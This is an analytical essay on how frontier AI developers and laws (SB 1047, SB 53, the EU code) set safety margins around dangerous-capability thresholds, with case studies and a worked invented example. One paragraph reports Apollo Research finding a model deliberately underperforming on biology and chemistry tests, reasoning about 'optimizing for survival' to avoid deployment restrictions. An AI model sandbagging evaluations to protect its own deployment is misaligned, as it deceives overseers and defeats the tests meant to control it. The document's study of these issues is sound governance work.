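An alert can also be based on expert assessments and other evidence instead of a score. When a model triggers an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the original threshold was badly set, but it also lets Google change the threshold after a model has crossed it.

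Google tries to test models with the scaffolding, inference compute and other additions that people are likely to use. It accepts that outsiders may work much harder than it does to bring out a model's abilities, and that its evaluations therefore need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doubts that anyone will try harder than Google to speed up its own research. This exception seems fair, at least for a closed model.

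Version 3.1 of Google's framework added lower "tracked" levels for some risks. A model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness if Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. The definition of the level therefore includes the uncertainty. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, welcomed the new levels but criticised the framework's continued reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The adjustable alert is a good example of this reliance.

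Under its policy, Anthropic makes a case that risk is low rather than showing that a model is a given distance from a capability threshold. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it publishes Risk Reports every three to six months that set out the capability evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk. The policy commits Anthropic to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, which is less specific than a minimum standard for eliciting a model's capabilities.

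Some of Anthropic's thresholds contain numbers. One concerns models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This defines the dangerous level, but not how far below it the company should act. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the "strong argument" standard belongs mainly to the recommendations. Anthropic expects to meet some of these recommendations but doesn't commit to meeting all of them on its own.

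GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concluded, on balance, that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments. The sixfold buffer supports the paper's conclusion, since Anthropic couldn't reliably measure it, which made it a poor safeguard. But using a number did make the failure easy to recognise, and it will be much harder to show that an argument wasn't "strong" enough.

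xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. For biological and chemical weapons, it accepted a system for deployment if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. This is a limit on how often the safeguards fail, not on what the model knows. It is precise and easy to check, but a test can still mislead. If a system answers 8 of 200 questions, it passes with a rate of 4%, yet the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 8%. A persistent attacker can also keep asking. With an independent 4% chance on each try, the attacker has about an 87% chance of getting at least one answer in 50 tries.

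### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than its earlier models had, without having determined that the model needed them. The threshold for needing them was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic science background in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons.

Anthropic had decided after an earlier launch that its next most advanced model would get these safeguards even if it hadn't yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before its own policy required them, and to start improving them early. A low score would therefore not have been enough to avoid the safeguards, so Anthropic had in effect chosen a margin wide enough to cover any result.

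The test results also supported caution. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a trial in which people drew up plans to acquire a biological weapon. Plans by people who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by those who had only the internet. Writing a plan is easier than obtaining and using a weapon, so the trial couldn't establish that the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic thought the result was close enough that it couldn't rule this out.

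The protections, known as ASL-3 (for AI Safety Level 3), include classifiers that screen for dangerous content, special access for trusted users, bug bounties and tighter security around the model's weights. In its current policy, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve on them. But in the same month as the launch, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the revision minor, but it shows that a company can apply safeguards early while reducing what they have to achieve.

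Anthropic handled a later uncertainty differently, taking part of the precaution attached to a threshold without declaring that the model might have crossed it. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

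### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as the first launch the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but couldn't rule it out.

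OpenAI set "canary" thresholds on three tests, each linked to a skill it had found in every serious past attack it studied. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag puzzles | Finding and exploiting weaknesses | Same as its successor | Same as its predecessor |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on real web applications | Consistency | 87% | 90% |
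| Cyber Range, attacks on a simulated network | Carrying out a whole operation | 53% | 80% |

This margin comes from using tests that are easier than a real attack. Even the simulated networks had no active defenders to interrupt an attack, and they contained less distracting clutter than a real company's network. OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability, yet it acted as soon as a model passed them.

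The size of that room is hard to judge, because the cybersecurity assessment doesn't give the passing scores. But OpenAI had cleared GPT-5.2-Codex partly because the model wasn't consistent enough. If OpenAI measured consistency by CVE-Bench alone, the passing score was above 87% and no higher than 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so even if all 102 runs were independent, the difference between the two models' scores would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. Random variation could easily explain the 3-point gap between the model that fell short of the passing score and the one that reached it.

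The improvement on the Cyber Range was larger, from 8 of 15 scenarios to 12, and OpenAI also considered other evidence. But if consistency was decisive, OpenAI cleared GPT-5.2-Codex based on a difference that the test couldn't measure reliably. With a margin of 5 points on CVE-Bench, the High safeguards would have applied one model earlier.

OpenAI's elicitation was fairly generous in some places. On the Cyber Range, a model passed a scenario if it succeeded in any of 16 attempts. In biology, where OpenAI already treated the model as High, it counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. On one biology test, GPT-5.3-Codex refused or deliberately limited its answers on 8.3% of the questions, and GPT-5.2-Thinking did so on 30%. If a model answers half the questions correctly and refuses another 30%, this rule raises its score from 50% to 80%. That probably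 overstates the model's knowledge, but it prevents safety training from hiding a dangerous ability.

The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, let the model take up to 1,000 turns per challenge and told it to continue when it gave up too soon. The model succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. It did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex in vulnerability research, at 72% against 75%, and solved none of the challenges in a harder test of multi-stage operations. OpenAI still designated the model High, although it could have used that last result to argue against doing so. The "cannot rule out" standard therefore had some effect in this case.

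Apollo Research also tested the model and found that it sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A precautionary designation protects against this because the company applies the safeguards even if the model scores low in biology. It doesn't protect against underperformance in areas where the company still relies on test results, as OpenAI did when it ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement for the same model.

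After the High cyber designation, OpenAI still released the model, but with safeguards. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, monitored conversations for dangerous use, tracked risk by account and could send some high-risk requests to a less capable model. Logged-in users had access to the advanced cyber abilities by default, and only those who frequently used the riskier functions had to verify their identity.

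### GPT-6 Astra and the meaning of "cannot rule out"

OpenAI reasoned the same way about GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. It couldn't rule out that the model had reached Critical, the level above High, and took precautions before classifying it as Critical in September. The highest cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework includes models that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

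Astra is the only one of the three models whose developer later confirmed the capability level it had been worried about. This supports the precaution, but the confirmation came only weeks after the warning. A company that waited for certainty would have lost little time, but it would have started too late if its safeguards took several months to prepare.

OpenAI's current framework gives this practice as its example of a safety margin. No test rules out a dangerous ability completely, so a company has to decide how much doubt it will accept. Two companies could agree that there is a 3% chance that a model has the ability but disagree about whether that is low enough to say they have ruled it out.

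These three decisions also give a flattering picture of the industry, because companies have more reason to publicise a precaution than a narrow pass. They normally make no special announcement when a model falls just below a threshold. GPT-5.2-Codex is a partial exception, because OpenAI mentioned its result when explaining the decision about its successor.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

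Within days of the launch, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 and its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group argued that the precautionary High designation for cybersecurity triggered a duty to add safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model itself deceiving people, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have added these safeguards before release.

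OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. In its view, the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Calvin, who had worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors and was by then at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

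OpenAI also said that its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in the model, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and had used substitute tests. The Midas Project thought this was not enough because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI seems to have treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It applied safeguards for hacking because it couldn't rule out the ability, but omitted them for autonomy because its tests hadn't demonstrated the ability. Its system card describes the Cyber Range results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", although an improvement doesn't prove that the model had reached the relevant level. If OpenAI had also applied its "cannot rule out" standard to autonomy, it would have struggled to justify omitting those safeguards.

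It is unclear whether OpenAI broke the law. If OpenAI read its framework correctly, it had to apply the extra safeguards only to a model with long-range autonomy, and it may not have promised to leave a margin when testing for that. The complaint is stronger if the framework's meaning was already clear when OpenAI released the model, because an explanation published that day can't easily change an existing promise. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the state's November lawsuit against OpenAI relied on older laws.

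The case also shows that an ambiguity in one safety rule can matter more than the margin in another. OpenAI was cautious about the model's cyber score, but the dispute was over which safeguards it then had to apply. Its new framework for SB 53 describes safeguards mostly in general terms, so a similar complaint might now be harder to bring.

Anthropic's October 2024 admissions would have raised the same kind of legal question if SB 53 had been in force and the policy had been its framework under the Act. The company itself disclosed that it had not established the sixfold buffer and had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and said that these lapses posed minimal risk. A company has less reason to volunteer such information when the law penalises broken promises.

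After OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, a group of state attorneys general (2026) made a different complaint. In August 2026, they told OpenAI that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. Their letter quotes reports that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and that its employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI may have had evidence of a model's abilities that nobody had read, which is another reason for a margin.

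### What outsiders can see

System cards give the public more information about tests than about margins. The GPT-5.3-Codex card lists its evaluations, includes their weaknesses and describes Irregular's methods in some detail. A reader can tell that OpenAI acted before it had proof. But the card doesn't give the passing scores, so the reader can't calculate how far below them any earlier model was. The card also only summarises an internal report on safeguards, parts of which OpenAI considers unsuitable for publication because they could help attackers.

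Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement of the Act depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Midas Project could make its case because public documents showed both the rule and the missing safeguards. An outsider couldn't make such a case if a company reduced an unpublished margin from 10 points to 3.

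The AI Office should see much more, because signatories have to explain their margins to it. In OpenAI's case, that should include what "appropriate safety margins" meant for a particular model. The Office could also check whether the company applies the "cannot rule out" standard consistently across risks.

In its voluntary policy, Anthropic promises to share each full Risk Report with at least 200 employees and to disclose where it has redacted the public version. If a report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions hide important information, an outside reviewer must see the report and publish an assessment. For other reports, Anthropic aims to get outside review but is required to only if the trust that helps govern the company requests it. The reviewer could criticise a weak safety argument, but Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible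 Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

Independent comparisons of company practice must rely mostly on public documents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* and *Indicator Risk Governance* (both 2025) compare eight developers' practices with the EU code's rules on judging whether risk is acceptable and whether to proceed. They list published frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers twelve developers, also lists no policy from those three.

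These comparisons also go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute used frameworks from April to September 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had replaced theirs, and OpenAI had added its document for regulators. A researcher can use the new texts to check whether a company mentions a margin and how it describes elicitation, but not whether the margin was wide enough for a particular model.

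## One test result judged under each text

This section uses an invented case. A developer gives a new closed model 600 tasks that stand in for the steps of a biological attack, and the model solves 44% of them. The developer treats a score of 60% as dangerous, so the model is 16 percentage points below that threshold before any allowance for error.

The developer's engineers think better scaffolding could add up to 5 points and fine-tuning by outside experts up to 9. They allow another 4 points for sampling error, about half the width of a 95% confidence interval for this score on 600 independent tasks.

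So that all the texts apply, assume the model took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power to train. Assume also that its developer had more than $500 million in revenue last year and has signed the EU code's safety chapter.

### Three ways to combine the errors

| Method | Calculation | Result | Against the 60% line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight sum | 44 + 5 + 9 + 4 | 62% | Above |
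| Leave out fine-tuning | 44 + 5 + 4 | 53% | Below |
| Treat as independent errors | 44 + √(5² + 9² + 4²) | About 55% | Below |

The straight sum, 62%, looks pessimistic but isn't a worst case. It takes every estimate at its limit, and all three errors are unlikely to be at their largest together. The two gains may also overlap, since fine-tuning adds nothing on a task that better scaffolding has already solved. However, a fine-tuned model might make better use of the scaffolding, which would push the combined gain above 14 points, and the sum doesn't account for sandbagging or techniques not yet invented.

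Leaving out fine-tuning makes sense only if nobody outside the company can fine-tune the model. That requires that the developer not sell fine-tuning as a service and that nobody steal the weights. The 53% figure therefore depends partly on the company's security. If there is a 5% chance that someone steals the weights, there is a 95% chance that 53% is the right figure and a 5% chance that 62% is. Averaging the two gives about 53.5%, which hides the fact that the model crosses the line at 62% but not at 53%.

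The third method squares the errors, adds the squares and takes the square root, which gives about 11 points instead of 18. Laboratories often combine measurement errors this way. It works when the errors are independent and can go in either direction, because an error that makes the result too high will sometimes cancel one that makes it too low.

Of the three errors here, only sampling error can go in either direction. An attacker who finds that some scaffolding lowers the model's score will stop using it, so in practice scaffolding and fine-tuning only raise the score. If both add their full gains, the model reaches 58% even with no sampling error, so the third method's 55% is too low.

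The errors may not be independent either. A team that underestimated the gain from scaffolding because it had too little time with the model probably underestimated the gain from fine-tuning for the same reason.

A sounder method is to add the expected gains first and then combine only the uncertainty around them. The answer then depends on what the engineers meant by "up to":

- If every gain between zero and the limit is equally likely, the average gains are 2.5 and 4.5 points. The best estimate is 51%, the top of the 95% range is about 58%, and the chance that the model is above 60% is well below 1%.
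- If a competent attacker would get the full gains, the best estimate is 58%. Only sampling error remains, the range is 54% to 62%, and the chance that the model is above 60% is about one in six.

The same three numbers support very different conclusions depending on the formula. Before choosing one, the developer should ask its engineers whether 5 and 9 are the gains they expect from a skilled attacker or the largest they can imagine.

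None of the texts specifies a method. The spring versions of SB 1047 listed expert fine-tuning, other modifications and the margin separately, which hints at an allowance for each, but the bill had no rule for combining them. The EU code requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods for estimating risk, and Samwald and colleagues list a score, a matrix and a probability distribution among the acceptable formats.

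### SB 1047 in spring 2024

The developer could not have used the 53% reading under the April 2024 text of SB 1047. That text counted the results of expert fine-tuning, with no exception for closed models, so the developer would have had to include the 9 points from fine-tuning.

With the straight sum, the developer could not "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, so it would have lost the exemption. With the third method, it could have tried to claim the exemption at 55%, but this would have been risky because 55% is arguably "close" to 60%. If a competitor had already found that this formula understates one-sided gains, the developer could not have called the problem unforeseeable.

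The developer would also have had to choose a method before training, because switching from the sum to the square root after seeing the 44% would have meant sending the regulator a revised protocol.

Losing the exemption would not have stopped the release. The protocol had to give reasonable assurance either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. At 62%, the developer could no longer rely on the first option, so it would have had to rely entirely on its safeguards. It might have filtered answers about pathogens and given detailed biology help only to vetted laboratories. The bill barred the release only if an unreasonable risk remained with those safeguards in place.

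The developer's yearly certificate had to cover hazardous capabilities that the model "possesses or may reasonably possess". The words "may reasonably possess" fit this case well, because the developer estimated the 62% rather than measuring it.

The Frontier Model Division could have told the Attorney General about a possible violation but could not have blocked the release. Under the California Legislature's June text, a court could have ordered the developer to delete the model and its weights. Such an order would have required injury, theft, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, so a doubtful formula would not have been enough.

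### SB 1047 as passed

Under the final version of SB 1047, crossing the developer's 60% line would have had no legal effect of its own. All three readings would have been evidence on whether the model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm and whether its release posed an unreasonable risk.

Dropping the exemption made little difference to this model, which probably would not have qualified, but it mattered more for weaker models. Under the spring text, the developer of a covered model that solved 5% of the tasks might have escaped most duties, whereas under the final text no test result could have released the developer from them. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the change regrettable because it made the bill more costly without improving safety.

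The final text no longer required developers to count whatever experts could get from fine-tuning, so the developer of a closed model could have treated 53% as the score in ordinary use and 62% as the score if the weights were stolen. Each case would have needed different precautions. Filters and monitoring help only while the model runs on the company's servers, so the risk of theft calls for better protection of the weights.

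A developer that relied on the 55% figure to release the model with no extra safeguards would have had a weak defence if someone used the model in an attack. To show that the developer's investigation lacked rigour, the state could have called a statistician to explain why one-sided gains don't cancel out. If the developer had added strong safeguards, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done in doubtful cases, the choice of formula would have mattered much less.

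The final text of SB 1047 also required the developer to keep its test records for as long as the model was available and for five years afterwards. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign the annual statement and describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials they had reviewed. An executive who signed without reviewing how the company got from 44% to 55% would have had to omit that analysis from those materials.

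### Two frameworks under SB 53

Under SB 53, what the result means depends on the framework the developer has already published. Suppose that framework sets the threshold at 60% and mentions no buffer. The model's score of 44% is below the threshold, so the framework requires nothing more. The Act doesn't require the developer to add 18 points or any other margin.

Now suppose the framework promises a 20-point buffer and extra safeguards for any model that reaches 60% with the buffer added. The total is 64%, so the developer must apply the safeguards. Because it promised 20 points, it can't argue that its engineers' estimates add up to 18, or to 11 with the more convenient formula. If it releases the model without the safeguards, it violates the Act.

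A framework can also commit the developer to a method without setting a number. If the developer commits to adding the upper estimate for each known source of error, the total is 62% and the safeguards are required. If the developer commits only to "account for uncertainty", it can choose the 55% figure and will probably face no penalty.

The developer with no buffer still has to be careful about what it tells the public. If it announces that the model tested "well below" the danger threshold while an internal memo gives 62% as the likely ceiling, the Attorney General could call the announcement materially misleading about catastrophic risk. The developer would struggle to claim good faith if the announcement's writer had read the memo. Announcing that the model scored 44% against a threshold of 60% would be safer, though a reader might still draw the wrong conclusion.

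The developer may not have to disclose the memo. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. If the engineers made their estimates as part of such an assessment, the summary should reflect them. If they wrote the memo on their own initiative, the developer can argue that the duty doesn't cover it. A developer that doesn't want to publish awkward estimates therefore has a reason to keep the assessment under its framework short.

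An employee responsible for these risks could still take the memo to the Attorney General. A one-in-six chance of crossing a threshold for biological weapons might well be a substantial enough danger for the Act's whistleblower protection to apply.

### The EU code

A signatory would have trouble basing its margin on any of the three readings as they stand, because the code's elicitation standard doesn't let it estimate what it ought to test. If its engineers believe ordinary fine-tuning would add 9 points, they should fine-tune the model and rerun the test.

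Suppose the developer does this and also builds the better scaffolding. The score rises to 56%, two points below the predicted 58%, because both improvements helped with some of the same tasks. Adding 4 points for sampling error brings the total to 60%, which is the threshold. Since the developer has not yet allowed for techniques that appear after the test or for a model that holds back, it should treat the model as having reached the tier.

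The developer of a closed model can still argue that attackers will never get to fine-tune it, but under the code this argument fits better among the safeguards than in the capability score. The developer would accept that the model's ability is at 60% or more, then claim that secure weights keep attackers from reaching the last part of that ability. The code requires the developer to name the threat actors its security should stop, and the claim covers only those actors. If the security can stop criminals but not a foreign intelligence service, the fine-tuned score still applies to attacks by that service.

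A developer that treats security as a safeguard also needs to leave a margin for its failure. With the 53% reading, the developer would in effect assume perfect security, and readers who looked only at the total would not see that assumption.

The developer then adds filters, vetting and monitoring. These reduce the number of people who can use the ability, but they don't lower the 60%. The developer may release the model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

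The developer could also express its estimate as a one-in-six chance that a skilled attacker gets the original model above 60%. The code sets no acceptable probability, but a signatory would struggle to justify releasing a model at those odds without further safeguards when the harm is a biological attack.

The AI Office could question the 55% calculation without testing anything. Anyone with some training in statistics could see from the Model Report that the formula treats a one-way gain as a two-way error. The 53% calculation takes more work to challenge, because the AI Office would have to judge the company's security.

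### If someone steals the weights

The 53% reading holds only while the weights stay secret, so it matters whether anyone outside the company would hear of a theft.

The spring versions of SB 1047 required developers to report the theft of a model's weights only if the model had no exemption. A developer that had claimed the exemption at 55% would not have had to report a theft, at least until somebody used a hazardous capability. This was a poor rule, since the theft of a model that had barely qualified for the exemption would make expert fine-tuning far more likely. The final bill required developers to report the theft of any covered model if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

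Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer in this case could therefore know that its weights had been stolen, and that an expert could now add 9 points, without having to report the theft to the state.

The EU code is stricter. A signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and the code explicitly includes theft of the model's weights. If the case for releasing the model partly relied on its weights being secure, the signatory must also update its Model Report, because that case no longer holds.

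### If the developer releases the weights

Releasing the weights affects the calculation much as a theft would. Anyone can then fine-tune the model, so the 53% reading is no longer credible. The straight sum of 62% is the more natural starting point, and people will have years to raise the score further.

In spring 2024, SB 1047 already counted expert fine-tuning, so the 62% would have stayed the same. But the developer would have found it much harder to show that its safeguards worked, because filters on a company's servers don't affect someone who runs a copy on their own computer. The June text, however, no longer required the developer to be able to shut down copies it had released under a standard open licence.

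Under SB 1047 as passed, the duty to be able to shut down the model covered only copies that the developer controlled. The duty to take reasonable care over safeguards also covered copies outside the developer's control, including versions that other people had fine-tuned. The developer could not have used its licence to make users accept all responsibility, because the bill voided any term that shifted liability for a violation in exchange for access to the model.

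SB 53 treats making a model available for modification or copying as deployment, so the developer must publish the same transparency report as for a closed release. It doesn't have to leave a wider safety margin unless its framework commits it to one. The framework must also describe how the developer protects its unreleased model weights, but this requirement doesn't cover weights it has released.

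The EU code's security duties likewise end once the weights are available for download. But the model's safeguards must be robust enough for the way the developer distributes it, including against people who fine-tune the model to remove them. The code mentions withholding the weights at first as one option. The developer could sell access for six months, watch how people use the model and what they get out of it, and then decide whether to release the weights, since it can't withdraw them afterwards.

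| Text | What the developer must do | What it must write down | Who can object | What changes if it releases the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, spring 2024 (superseded) | At 62%, give up the exemption and add reasonable safeguards; no release if unreasonable risk remains | A protocol with tests, passing results and the margin; a yearly certificate | The Frontier Model Division, by advising the Attorney General; the Attorney General, in court; employees | The 62% stays, but safeguards are harder to defend; from June, no need to be able to shut down openly licensed copies |
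| SB 1047 as passed (vetoed) | Take reasonable care in testing and safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | A protocol, repeatable test records and a signed yearly statement | The Attorney General, in court; the auditor, in its report; employees | Reasonable care extends to other people's fine-tuned versions; a licence can't shift liability to users |
| SB 53 (in force) | Follow its own framework: nothing extra with no buffer, safeguards with a 20-point buffer | A published framework and summaries of its risk assessments | The Attorney General, for violations; employees who work on these risks | The release counts as deployment; no wider margin unless the framework promises one |
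| EU code (for signatories) | Test with fine-tuning, choose and justify a margin, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable after safeguards | A framework and a Model Report with details of the margin | The AI Office, which can question the margin and test the model; outside evaluators, in their reports | Secure weights no longer count as a safeguard; the others must withstand fine-tuning |
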